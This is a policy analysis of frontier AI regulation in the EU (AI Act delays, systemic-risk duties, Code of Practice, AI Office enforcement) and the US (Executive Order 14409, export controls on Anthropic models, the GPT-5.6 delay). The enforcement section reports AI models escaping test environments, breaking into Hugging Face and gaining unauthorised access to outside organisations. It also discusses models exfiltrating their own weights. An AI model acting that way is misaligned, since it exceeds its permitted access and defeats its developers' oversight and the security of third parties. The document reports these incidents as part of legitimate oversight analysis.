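Standards are late too. The requirements often use words like "appropriate" and "sufficient", and without standards, a company checking its own hiring tool has to decide what those words mean. The Commission's guidelines on which systems are high-risk were also overdue. The Act set a deadline of February 2, 2026, but the law firm Paul, Weiss was still describing them as drafts after the Omnibus appeared in July.

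A biometrics company can't choose the internal check until there are standards or common specifications to follow. Late standards therefore send more companies to notified bodies, which also need time to qualify. The Omnibus is meant to relieve the shortage of notified bodies by letting organisations that already certify products under Annex I assess the AI in them, if they meet certain conditions and apply for full designation by January 28, 2028. The Commission can also write common specifications itself if the standards organisations miss their deadlines.

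Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*, reports a Commission cost estimate of €23,850 to €40,400 per system for certain high-risk systems. A large bank could absorb that easily, but a start-up with one product and a few customers might struggle. The Act lets small companies use simpler documentation, and the Omnibus extends this to somewhat larger companies. The legal scholar Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the demands on high-risk systems excessive and the changes "more cosmetic than real".

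### What the Digital Omnibus postponed

The Commission published its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) on November 19, 2025. Talks between the EU institutions failed in late April 2026, but they reached a deal on May 7 after nine hours of negotiation, according to AI Law Wiki. The law took effect on July 27, six days before the rules for Annex III systems would have started to apply.

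| Systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| AI in products under Annex I, such as medical devices | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

The Omnibus attributes the delay to the lateness of both the standards and the national authorities, and warns that keeping the old dates could have significantly raised companies' costs. Banks, which use AI for credit scoring, welcomed the extra time, according to *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* (Clancy, 2026). The delay doesn't cover the whole Act, and the National Law Review warns companies not to treat it as a general pause.

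Raposo complains that the EU has only delayed the requirements, since companies will face much the same demands when the new dates arrive. The opposite objection is that job applicants and borrowers, whom companies already screen and score with AI, will now wait another 16 months for the Act's protection. Both objections have some force. It made little sense to enforce requirements before companies could find out how to meet them, but the new dates are fixed, and the standards could be late again.

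Some systems will go without assessment for longer. If a provider lawfully puts a system on the market before the new date, the high-risk rules won't apply to it until its design changes significantly, and the provider can keep selling identical copies. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case, but systems for private customers have no such deadline. A hiring tool that goes on sale in November 2027 could therefore stay on the market for years without an assessment, and its provider would have a reason to put off major improvements.

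## The EU approach to the most capable general-purpose models

Chapter V of the AI Act covers dangers that the high-risk rules leave out, such as a model's ability to break into computer networks. It creates a category for the most capable models, "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". Their developers must test them, reduce the dangers they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The AI Office can demand information, test a model itself and ask the developer to withdraw it, but developers do not need the office's approval to release a model.

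These duties began on August 2, 2025. The Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules but did not change that date. According to the European Commission, developers have until August 2, 2027 to bring models that were on the EU market before the duties began into compliance.

### How a model enters the category

The Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the most advanced capabilities of general-purpose models. The risk must significantly affect the EU market, through the model's reach or through harm to things like public health and security, and it must be able to spread widely through the products that companies build on the model. The European Commission's *Article 51* sets out two ways for a model to be classified as having systemic risk.

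A model enters the category automatically if it has "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The law presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the threshold in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill. Belfield estimates that GPT-4, released in 2023, used about twice the EU threshold, so the threshold covers many models that are no longer near the frontier. The Commission must update it when the technology makes that necessary, and can do so without a new law.

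The European Commission can also designate a model that has equivalent capabilities or impact, either on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert", a formal warning from a scientific panel of independent experts. The criteria include the model's size, its test results and its number of users. The Commission notes that a model's autonomy or its use of tools can be decisive, so a model trained with less computation could be designated because it works well as an agent.

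Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the condition for high-impact capabilities, or of learning that it will. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, a passage from the Act's preamble, notes that developers reserve computing power well before they train a large model. They therefore usually know early that a model will pass the threshold, and the Commission may hear about it before training has finished. The Commission can also designate a model that the developer hasn't reported.

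The developer can contest the classification when it sends the notice. It has to show that, exceptionally, the model's specific characteristics mean it poses no systemic risk. A company might argue that an inefficient training run had produced a model far less capable than the leading ones. If the evidence is too weak, the Commission rejects the argument and the model stays in the category. A developer whose model the Commission has designated can ask for a reassessment after six months, but it must give new reasons. The Commission must publish a list of the models in the category, while protecting trade secrets.

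Companies that modify someone else's model can become responsible for the result. Commission guidelines from July 2025 suggest treating a company as the provider of a new systemic-risk model if it retrains an existing one with more than a third of the computation used for the original. Most businesses that adapt a model for their own customers use far less.

### What the law requires of developers

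Article 53 requires the developer of any general-purpose model to keep a technical file covering the model's training, testing and evaluation results, and to show it to the AI Office on request. The developer must also give companies that build on the model the information they need, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content. Open-source models are exempt from the duties to keep a technical file and to inform those companies, unless they pose systemic risk. Article 54 requires developers outside the EU to appoint a representative in the EU before they release a model there.

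Article 55 adds four duties for systemic-risk models. Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* reproduces the current wording.

The developer must evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave or get around its safeguards. Article 55 sets no date for these evaluations, but the preamble calls for them "in particular" before a model first goes on the market. The preamble also allows the developer to do the testing itself or use independent testers.

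The developer must also assess and reduce systemic risks from the model's development, release or use. Covering development has become important because the most serious incidents of summer 2026 happened during tests inside AI companies.

Third, the developer must report serious incidents and possible corrections to the AI Office without undue delay. The Act's definition covers death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and violations of laws that protect fundamental rights. Finally, the developer must protect the model and the computers that store it from attack.

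Article 55 doesn't set a passing score, such as a limit on how much a model may help with a biological weapon or a minimum number of hours its safeguards should withstand attack. The Code of Practice provides some of that detail.

### What the Code of Practice asks before release

Independent experts drafted the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, and the Commission published it on July 10, 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which applies only to systemic-risk models.

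A company that signs the safety chapter starts by writing a framework, a standing document on how it will manage its models' risks. The framework defines levels of risk, often by what a model can do, and the protections each level requires. It also estimates when the company's models will reach the next level and names the people responsible for the decisions. The company gives the AI Office an unredacted copy.

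The company then applies the framework to each model. It must always examine four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; help with cyberattacks; loss of human control over the model; and large-scale manipulation of people. For each risk, it describes how the harm could occur, tests the model, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. The tests can include attacks on the safeguards and experiments that measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task. If the real information is secret, testers can use substitute questions.

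A signatory promises to go ahead with development or release only if it judges the risks acceptable, with a safety margin for errors in the tests. If the risks are not acceptable, it must add protections, restrict the model or hold it back. This is the closest the EU rules come to a check that a model must pass before release. But the company wrote the criteria in its own framework and decides whether the model meets them.

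It explains that decision in a model report to the AI Office. The report describes the model, the tests and the protections, gives the reasons for going ahead, and states what could make those reasons invalid. The table shows the main deadlines.

| Time | What a signatory does |
|---|---|
| Within two weeks of knowing that a model will meet the condition | Notifies the Commission, as the Act itself requires |
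| Within four weeks of that notice, and at least two weeks before release | Completes its framework |
| At chosen points during development | Runs lighter evaluations |
| By the day of release | Sends the model report to the AI Office |
| At least every six months after release, for its most capable models | Updates the model report |

A company acting in good faith can send the full report up to 15 business days late if, by the day of release, it provides an interim version that explains why it is going ahead. The AI Office may then see most of the test results only after release. Senator Warner's September bill would give its board the model itself 45 days before release.

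Signatories must also bring in qualified independent evaluators, with two exceptions. The first is for a model that is about as safe as one that has already been through the full process, judged separately for each risk. The second is for a company that searched early, for instance with a public call lasting 20 business days, and found nobody suitable. The company must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Both exceptions are sensible, since repeating every test on a slightly weaker model would waste scarce experts' time. But the company makes the comparison and runs the search, so the rule depends on the AI Office checking the company's reasons.

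The Code also exempts companies from guarding a model's weights if the model is less capable than one whose weights are already public, since a thief would gain little from the weaker model.

The Code adds deadlines to the AI Act's requirement to report serious incidents "without undue delay". A company must submit a first report within two days if a model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The five-day deadline applies when a model copies its own weights out of the company.

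### Who signed, and what signing changes

The Commission's first list of signatories, in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and called the copyright provisions an overreach. Meta refused to sign, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued that the Code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. The large Chinese developers, such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, were not on the list either. According to the Commission, most of the relevant developers had signed and were following the Code by the summer of 2026.

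A company that refuses to sign the Code of Practice still has all the duties in Articles 53 to 55. Signing gives a company a recognised way to show that it meets those duties until the EU publishes a harmonised standard. The standard will offer stronger protection than the Code because companies that follow it will be legally presumed to comply, as with the standards for high-risk systems. A developer that follows neither the Code nor a standard must show the Commission that its own methods are adequate. xAI must do this for transparency and copyright, and Meta must do it for all its duties.

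Although the Code is voluntary, signing it also reduces a developer's work and legal risk. In its 2025 guidelines, the Commission says it will focus on whether signatories keep to the Code, and warns that other developers may face more requests for information and for access to their models. The Commission must also take a company's commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

### What the AI Office can do

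The AI Office normally starts with informal talks about compliance. If these don't settle the matter, the Commission can formally request documents or information under Article 91, and a company that gives a false or incomplete answer risks a fine.

Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the AI Office evaluate a model itself after consulting a board of representatives from the member states. It can do so to check a developer's compliance if the information it has requested is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk, whether or not that information is sufficient. The Commission can appoint outside experts to run the tests. It can demand access to the model through an API (an interface that lets one program use another) or other technical means, and it can ask for source code. The request must give reasons and a deadline.

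Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the European Commission can ask a developer to meet the general duties in Articles 53 and 54, to reduce a systemic risk if an Article 92 evaluation has raised a serious and well-supported concern, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Each measure must be "necessary and appropriate". These requests are in effect orders, because the Commission can fine a developer that doesn't comply. A developer can also offer its own fixes, which the Commission can make binding.

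The provision that lets the Commission demand compliance has a drafting gap. It mentions Articles 53 and 54 but not Article 55, which contains the duties to test for and reduce systemic risks. If a developer skipped its adversarial testing, the Commission could still fine the developer and evaluate or restrict the model, but the article containing the compliance provision gives it no simple power to order the tests.

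Article 101 of the AI Act lets the European Commission fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, the same maximum as under the high-risk rules. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million. For a start-up with a turnover of €10 million, the maximum would exceed a year's sales, although the Commission has to keep any fine proportionate. The developer can respond to the Commission's preliminary findings before it imposes a fine, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

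The developer notifies the Commission that a model is coming and explains in the model report why it thinks the risks are acceptable, but it doesn't need approval, or even a reply to either, before it releases the model. The AI Office doesn't have to test any model. Officials worried by an early notice could ask for information and press the company to wait. It is less clear whether they could insist on testing an unreleased model, because Article 92 doesn't mention timing and the Act largely exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market.

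### The first four months of enforcement

The Commission gained these powers on August 2, 2026, a year after the duties began (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The detailed rules for evaluations and fines followed on August 10, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

On August 24 the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Developers of systemic-risk models got additional questions about Article 55, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers in the EU, had found the office very cooperative until then, and sees the requests as a sign that the office now expects companies to be ready. The office has also opened channels for complaints and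 whistleblowers.

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, confirmed the requests in September without naming the companies. Some developers didn't receive one because the Commission had already been in close contact with them, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). In October Virkkunen told the scientific panel that the questions included whether developers run their models in environments that the models can't break out of. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) adds that the requests also covered external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

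The question about secure environments followed incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic reported that Claude had reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. The office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin, who cites reporting by Euronews.

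The Commission could open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic in December 2026 or January 2027, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers. As of December 6, the Commission had announced no compulsory evaluation of a model, no order to restrict or withdraw one, and no fine under these rules.

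It is also unclear whether the Act covers the incidents in the two cases. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and lawyers cited by Constantin argue that this exemption covers the companies' tests. The Act does not exempt testing "in real world conditions", but it defines this as planned trials of a system for its intended purpose, which probably excludes an escape from a laboratory.

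The Commission's best reply is that Article 55 requires developers to assess risks that stem from a model's development, a requirement that would mean little if everything before release were exempt. Sources quoted by Stanciuc similarly suggest that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission's case would be stronger for a model that was already on the EU market when the incidents occurred, since the exemption covers only work before release. For a model that had never left the company, the lawyers' reading fits the text better, and the EU may have few powers over the internal deployment of the most advanced systems.

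### Access to models that companies hold back

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5, a model with exceptional hacking skills, only to a limited number of approved organisations. The EU gained access in September 2026, three months after the first selected partners, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026). Access went to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, not to the AI Office. BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the negotiations took five months and that ENISA was also testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

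The U.S. government influenced who could use the model during that time. Euronews' *Europe reacts to Anthropic halting access to top AI models* (2026) reported that Anthropic stopped access to both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June. Two weeks later, the company was allowed to restore Mythos 5 to certain U.S. organisations, according to Euronews' *Anthropic cleared to restore Mythos 5 to certain US organisations* (2026). European testers therefore depended on the company's consent, and for a while probably on the U.S. government's as well.

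ENISA's work may still reach the AI Office. The agency supports the Commission department that includes the office, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The same article quotes Virkkunen as promising, before the enforcement powers began, that access to models would "become mandatory" where necessary. There is no public sign that the AI Office has used that power to test Mythos 5 or any other model from 2026.

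The EU might not be able to use its powers under the AI Act on every model that a company holds back from general release. The duties apply to developers that place a model on the EU market, which means supplying it there for distribution or use in the course of business. A free trial for a few European banks would probably count, but offering a model only to American organisations probably would not, even if an attacker could use it against European networks. In that case, the EU could only ask the developer to cooperate.

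### The case for leaving the testing to developers

The design puts the burden of proof on the developer. The AI Office, which has about 40 staff working on AI safety, doesn't have to repeat every test and can focus on the cases that look worst. Developers can release fixes without waiting for approval. Their duties also continue after release, when users find abilities that the tests missed. Under a one-off approval, the developer might have nothing more to prove by then.

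The Code can change faster than the Act. If evaluators find a better way to test for sabotage, the Commission can encourage developers to adopt it without waiting for Parliament to pass a law. The Act already requires state-of-the-art methods, so a company can't keep using an old test just because the Code mentions it.

The regulator can withdraw a model as a last resort, but this does little about published weights such as Kimi K3's. Because the Act relies on correcting mistakes later, it is weakest for releases that nobody can undo, and it has no stricter procedure for them.

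### Too little independent testing, or too much work

Critics who want more outside scrutiny can point out that the developer defines the acceptable risk, runs most of the tests, chooses the external evaluators and decides whether an exception applies. A developer under commercial pressure could do all of this honestly and still set a lenient standard. EU law usually requires a notified body's certificate for software that reads medical scans, so it is odd that it requires no outside decision on a model that could help someone attack a hospital.

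The timing makes this worse, because when a report arrives on the day of release, the AI Office can learn about a problem but has almost no chance to prevent it. Enforcement has also been slow compared with the pace of new models. By early December, more than four months after the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents became public, the Commission was still reading the companies' answers. Some of that delay protects the companies' right to a fair hearing, but the delay would be less worrying if independent testers had already examined the models.

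A modest remedy would be to require the report several weeks before release and narrow the exceptions to using outside evaluators. Neither change would require the AI Office to approve anything.

Some companies, by contrast, complain that the rules are too burdensome. Google signed the Code but warned that it could slow Europe's development and use of AI and expose trade secrets. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked the EU to pause major parts of the Act for two years. A developer whose model passes the compute threshold has to write a framework, assess at least four kinds of risk, find outside evaluators and keep its reports up to date, even if the model is much less capable than the leading ones. Smaller European developers would have to build teams for this work, which large American companies already have.

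The Code reduces that burden by allowing lighter treatment of models that resemble ones already shown to be safe, and the Commission could reduce it further by raising the threshold. The frontier developers' objection to testing is weaker, because Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had published their own safety frameworks before the Code existed and already tested their models for dangerous cyber and biological capabilities. For these companies, the EU rules mainly add a regulator that can read the unredacted results and fines for breaking the rules.

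A developer that finds this too costly can release its model only outside Europe. European users would go without a useful product, and the AI Office would have no legal basis for testing the model, but attackers abroad could still use it against European targets.

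## The U.S. executive order that ties voluntary review to a capability threshold

Executive Order 14409 offers AI developers a way to show the government a new model early, but imposes no duty on them. The offer is meant for "covered frontier models", which are models whose cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold. Because the threshold is classified, a developer may have to ask officials whether its model is covered, whereas it can check its training run against the EU's published compute figure itself.

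President Trump signed the order on June 2, 2026. Ten days later the Commerce Department forced two Anthropic models off the market, and later that month the White House asked OpenAI to hold back one of its models. Those two interventions prompted much of the argument over whether the review is really voluntary.

### Mythos and the May draft

The order followed Anthropic's limited release of Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, when the company gave the model to a small group of partners but not to the public. According to *Anthropic's Project Glasswing* (Willison, 2026), the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic wanted to give the software industry time to find and fix flaws before attackers had a similar model.

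About 50 organisations took part at first. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that these participants had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws by early June, when the company added about 150 more organisations. These numbers support giving defenders a head start, but finding a flaw protects users only once someone fixes it and they install the fix.

In May the White House prepared an order that would make such head starts a regular practice. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) describes a leaked draft with most of the final order's features, including a classified benchmark led by the National Security Agency (NSA) and early access for "trusted partners". The draft also contained the final order's clause ruling out mandatory licensing, word for word. The main difference was that the draft would have let developers share a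 model with the government for up to 90 days before release.

Trump was due to sign the order on May 21 in front of AI executives, but the White House called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand. "I didn't like certain aspects of it," Trump told reporters, and he said it might get in the way of the American lead over China. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, had phoned him that morning and reportedly raised the concern that a voluntary review could become a licensing system. Trump had also spoken to Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk of xAI, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026).

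Some of the industry's doubts were more practical. One source asked Axios why the Treasury would take a leading role in finding and fixing software flaws, a job that usually falls to NIST and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The source also wondered whether the 90 days would stop companies from sharing a model with allied countries that wanted to run their own tests. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, cited by Frazier and Rozenshtein, pointed out that developers had recently released six models in three months, so the government might have had several reviews running at once. By contrast, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other figures on the pro-Trump right had urged the president days before the ceremony to make testing mandatory.

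The version that Trump signed 12 days later cut the window to 30 days and kept the Treasury's role.

### What Section 3 provides

Section 3 of the order gave the government 60 days, until August 1, to create a classified test and a voluntary framework for using it. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA led the work. They only had to consult NIST, which houses CAISI.

The test measures the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models, and a model above a threshold counts as a covered frontier model. The Federal Register text doesn't give the threshold score or describe the tasks, so it's unclear whether a model could pass the threshold by finding unknown flaws or only by completing a whole attack without help. Officials share the results with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

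The NSA director makes the "determination" after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. As the order is worded, this determination is about where the threshold lies. A separate clause lets developers ask "the Federal Government" whether a particular model has reached the threshold, but it doesn't name the official who answers. The NSA is likely to have a large influence on both decisions, because its director sets the threshold and few others can see the test.

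Under the voluntary framework, a developer can ask during development whether a model is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days, with protections for trade secrets and against insider theft. The developer can also work with officials to choose the trusted partners that get the model early, partly to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure. Another section of the order encourages access to such models for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities.

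Section 3 sets no passing score and gives nobody the power to delay a release. A developer could hand over a model for five days, learn that the NSA had concerns, and release it anyway. The section also rules out using its provisions to create mandatory licensing or preclearance. According to a legal analysis in Just Security, the administration could not lawfully have imposed such a scheme without statutory authority, and the order doesn't invoke any.

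That clause applies only to Section 3. Section 5 preserves any "authority granted by law to an executive department or agency", which includes the Commerce Department's control over exports. Section 5 also prevents anyone from using the order to enforce a right against the government in court. A developer that felt forced into a review would have to sue under some other law.

### When the 30 days run

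The order places the 30 days of government access before developers "plan to release such models to other trusted partners", which is earlier than public release. Many news reports describe the 30 days as a period before public release. Fortune (2026), reporting on the signing, wrote that the government could vet models "for up to a month before their public release". The Congressional Research Service gives the correct timing in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

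Suppose a developer plans to give its partners a model on October 1 and release it to the public on November 1. The government could have access from September 1, two months before the public. The order doesn't set how long the partners' access lasts before the public release, so the developer could also release the model to the public on October 2.

The earlier window gives the developer more time to fix a problem before public release. But it suits a test of hacking ability better than a test of safeguards, because the safeguards may still be unfinished.

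### The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The government's strongest intervention came on June 12, when a Commerce Department export control directive barred all foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Fable 5 was the public version of Mythos 5 (Brennan Center, 2026), and Anthropic had released it only days earlier. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

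The letter didn't explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says officials gave only spoken evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which essentially meant asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The company had seen a demonstration that found a few minor, known vulnerabilities, which it said other public models could find without a jailbreak. In the weeks before release, the U.S. government, UK AISI and others had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak.

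A senior official gave a different account in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, blaming Anthropic's response to the problem. It is hard to judge between the two accounts because the government did not publish the directive or its evidence.

The legal basis was most likely the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. This law lets the Commerce Department tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence for an activity that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The department has often used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but it had never used one as broadly as this, to cover every foreign national in the world.

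The department allowed a limited return of Mythos 5 in late June and withdrew all the controls on June 30. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", as quoted in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic made four commitments to work more closely with the government, and GovConWire lists pre-release access and evaluation among them. The order describes this kind of access as voluntary, but Anthropic promised it after its best models had been off sale for nearly three weeks.

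### The delay to GPT-5.6

While Fable 5 was still offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the U.S. government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A source said the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability. Officials were in effect already using a capability trigger more than five weeks before the official one was due.

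OpenAI began a limited preview on June 26. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), the company agreed to this as a short-term step but objected to making it the "long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users and cyber defenders. OpenAI also reported that the model was below the highest cyber risk level in the company's own safety framework. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, GPT-5.6 found bugs and some building blocks of an attack but did not produce a complete working attack on its own. A model can evidently fall below a company's most serious threshold and still worry the government, so which models are reviewed depends heavily on where the classified threshold is set.

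CAISI ran more tests while OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On July 7 a source told Axios that the administration had given the company a "green light". A White House official disputed the term in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026), saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies". OpenAI released the model to the public on July 9, 13 days after the preview began.

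### How voluntary the review is

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that the review is voluntary in name only. The think tank sees the action against Anthropic as an implicit threat to every other developer. OpenAI had just seen the government shut down a rival's main product, so it had good reason to agree to a request. Lutnick's use of the word "approve" supports this view, as does an Axios report that he wanted all the relevant parts of the government to have "tested and approved" GPT-5.6.

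The White House is right that no rule required OpenAI to wait. OpenAI had also been working with the administration on the release since before the directive against Anthropic, so it might have agreed to a limited launch anyway. The clearest test would be a developer refusing a request, which happened in neither case. Both cases also came before the agencies had finished the framework, so they are better evidence of the pressure the government can apply than of how the framework operates.

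Developers can legally decline a review under the order, but the government showed in June that it can use another law to take a model off the market. A company deciding whether to cooperate has to consider both. Even some of Trump's allies disliked the result, including Sacks, who warned that the United States would abandon its pro-innovation strategy "at our peril", according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026).

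### The unpublished framework

A White House official confirmed on August 3 that the framework was finished and that the administration would discuss it with companies the next day, but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House also refused to say who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Constantin (2026) in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. Large developers had read it by September, but the White House had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, sees this as helping the established companies, which can plan launches around the rules while smaller competitors can't.

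Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework in August under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on September 1. Allen (2026), writing for the group in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, says the framework covers certain models whose developers don't release their code to the public. If so, it may leave out open-weight models, which developers can't recall after release, but nobody can check this without the framework's text.

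The first documents arrived in mid-September. The 132 pages were almost entirely redacted and revealed little beyond the involvement of two White House technology officials, according to Marcus (2026) in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to the framework itself, its legal basis, the identities of the trusted partners, and the terms for companies joining the order's new clearinghouse for software flaws.

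On October 30, the government replied that it had found 30 relevant records, totaling 60 pages, and refused to release any part of them. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* notes that it refused despite an agreement with the group in September. The government did have to supply an index of the withheld records. The table is based on the summary in Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026).

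| Record | Date in 2026 | Pages | Grounds for secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | July 31 | 7 | National security, a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, and legal privilege |
| Draft executive order, including discussion of legal authority | May 24 | 7 | Legal privilege |
| 28 messages telling AI labs which partners could have early access | June 25 to September 17 | 46 | National security, the 2015 law, and confidential business information |

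The index shows that officials had cleared particular partners for early access. The first message has the same date as Axios' report on the GPT-5.6 request, so officials were apparently clearing partners five weeks before the framework was complete. The government says the partners' names come from confidential customer lists submitted to the National Cyber Director's office. That suggests developers propose customers and officials choose among them, though the index doesn't describe the procedure.

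Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the secrecy claims by early November. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asks which models the framework covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing them with foreign governments. UK AISI's tests depend on such sharing.

### The case for a classified cyber threshold

The administration says it keeps this information secret because disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". This reason is most convincing for the test itself. A good hacking test might use flaws that nobody has fixed, and publishing it would help attackers and could reveal which methods of attack American agencies know about. Secrecy also makes the results more reliable, because developers can't train a model on the tasks or adjust it to score just below the threshold.

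Restricting the trigger to cyber capabilities also has advantages. Mythos had given officials concrete evidence of a danger, and the NSA has the expertise to assess it. Early access is unusually useful for cyber capabilities because defenders can use the same model to find and repair flaws in their own systems. If a model could help design a pathogen, a month's early access wouldn't let a hospital protect its patients in the same way. A narrow trigger also spares most developers a review.

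The Congressional Research Service compares this approach to the treatment of lasers and sensors, which have civilian and military uses and are subject to international export controls. It notes that early testing may help the government find dangerous abilities sooner.

Frazier and Rozenshtein defended the May draft even with its 90-day window. They accepted that it would slow participating companies and might grow into a mandatory scheme, but thought the threat justified it. They argued that without a settled process, officials would still intervene, but through private contacts and on terms that varied from case to case. The directive against Anthropic, which came less than three weeks later, fits that prediction well. According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, the directive was not based on a formal test or agreed threshold.

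### Criticisms and proposed repairs

The main technical criticism is that too much depends on the NSA. In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists, a science policy group, reads the order as letting the NSA director both set the standard and decide which models meet it. No outside expert could then catch a mistake. For example, a dangerous agent could escape review if the test underestimated models that work with several tools at once.

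The federation wants the Pentagon to appoint federally funded research centres as independent assessors. Its candidates include MIT Lincoln Laboratory and the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University. They already have secure facilities and relevant experience, and they don't rely on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Federal agencies would still make the final decision.

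The Federation of American Scientists concedes that another assessor would take time and money, but considers this manageable because the centres already work under Defense Department contracts. Fitting another layer of review into 30 days could still be difficult. The contracts also limit the centres' independence, since the NSA is part of the same department. The centres would be well placed to correct a flawed test, but would find it harder to resist political pressure from a major customer.

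The federation also proposes that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners, after consulting the NSA and CISA. The criteria would be based on an organisation's function, so they might favour companies that run power grids or maintain widely used software. Publishing them would take little work and reveal nothing about the classified test, and the government could still keep the partners' names secret.

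The criteria for choosing partners matter because early access is valuable. A bank that gets a powerful model first can fix its systems while its competitors remain exposed. The Center for American Progress warns of a hypothetical case in which an administration secretly chooses the Republican National Committee as a partner and excludes the Democratic National Committee. Without published criteria, outsiders would struggle to detect such favouritism.

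The arguments for keeping the test secret are much weaker for the rest of the framework. Officials could publish who decides, how long they have and how a developer can object without revealing any of the test's tasks. Some of the seven pages may contain sensitive details, but the government's claim that it can't release any part of them is harder to accept, particularly after it has shown the framework to the companies it covers.

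Critics also object that a cyber-only threshold leaves out other serious dangers. A model that could substantially help with a biological weapon, or that behaved dangerously inside its developer's own systems, would not be covered if its hacking ability fell below the threshold. CAISI's separate agreements with developers partly answer this objection by allowing it to test for some of these risks. But Section 3 would still not provide for early government access to such a model or a stage with trusted partners.

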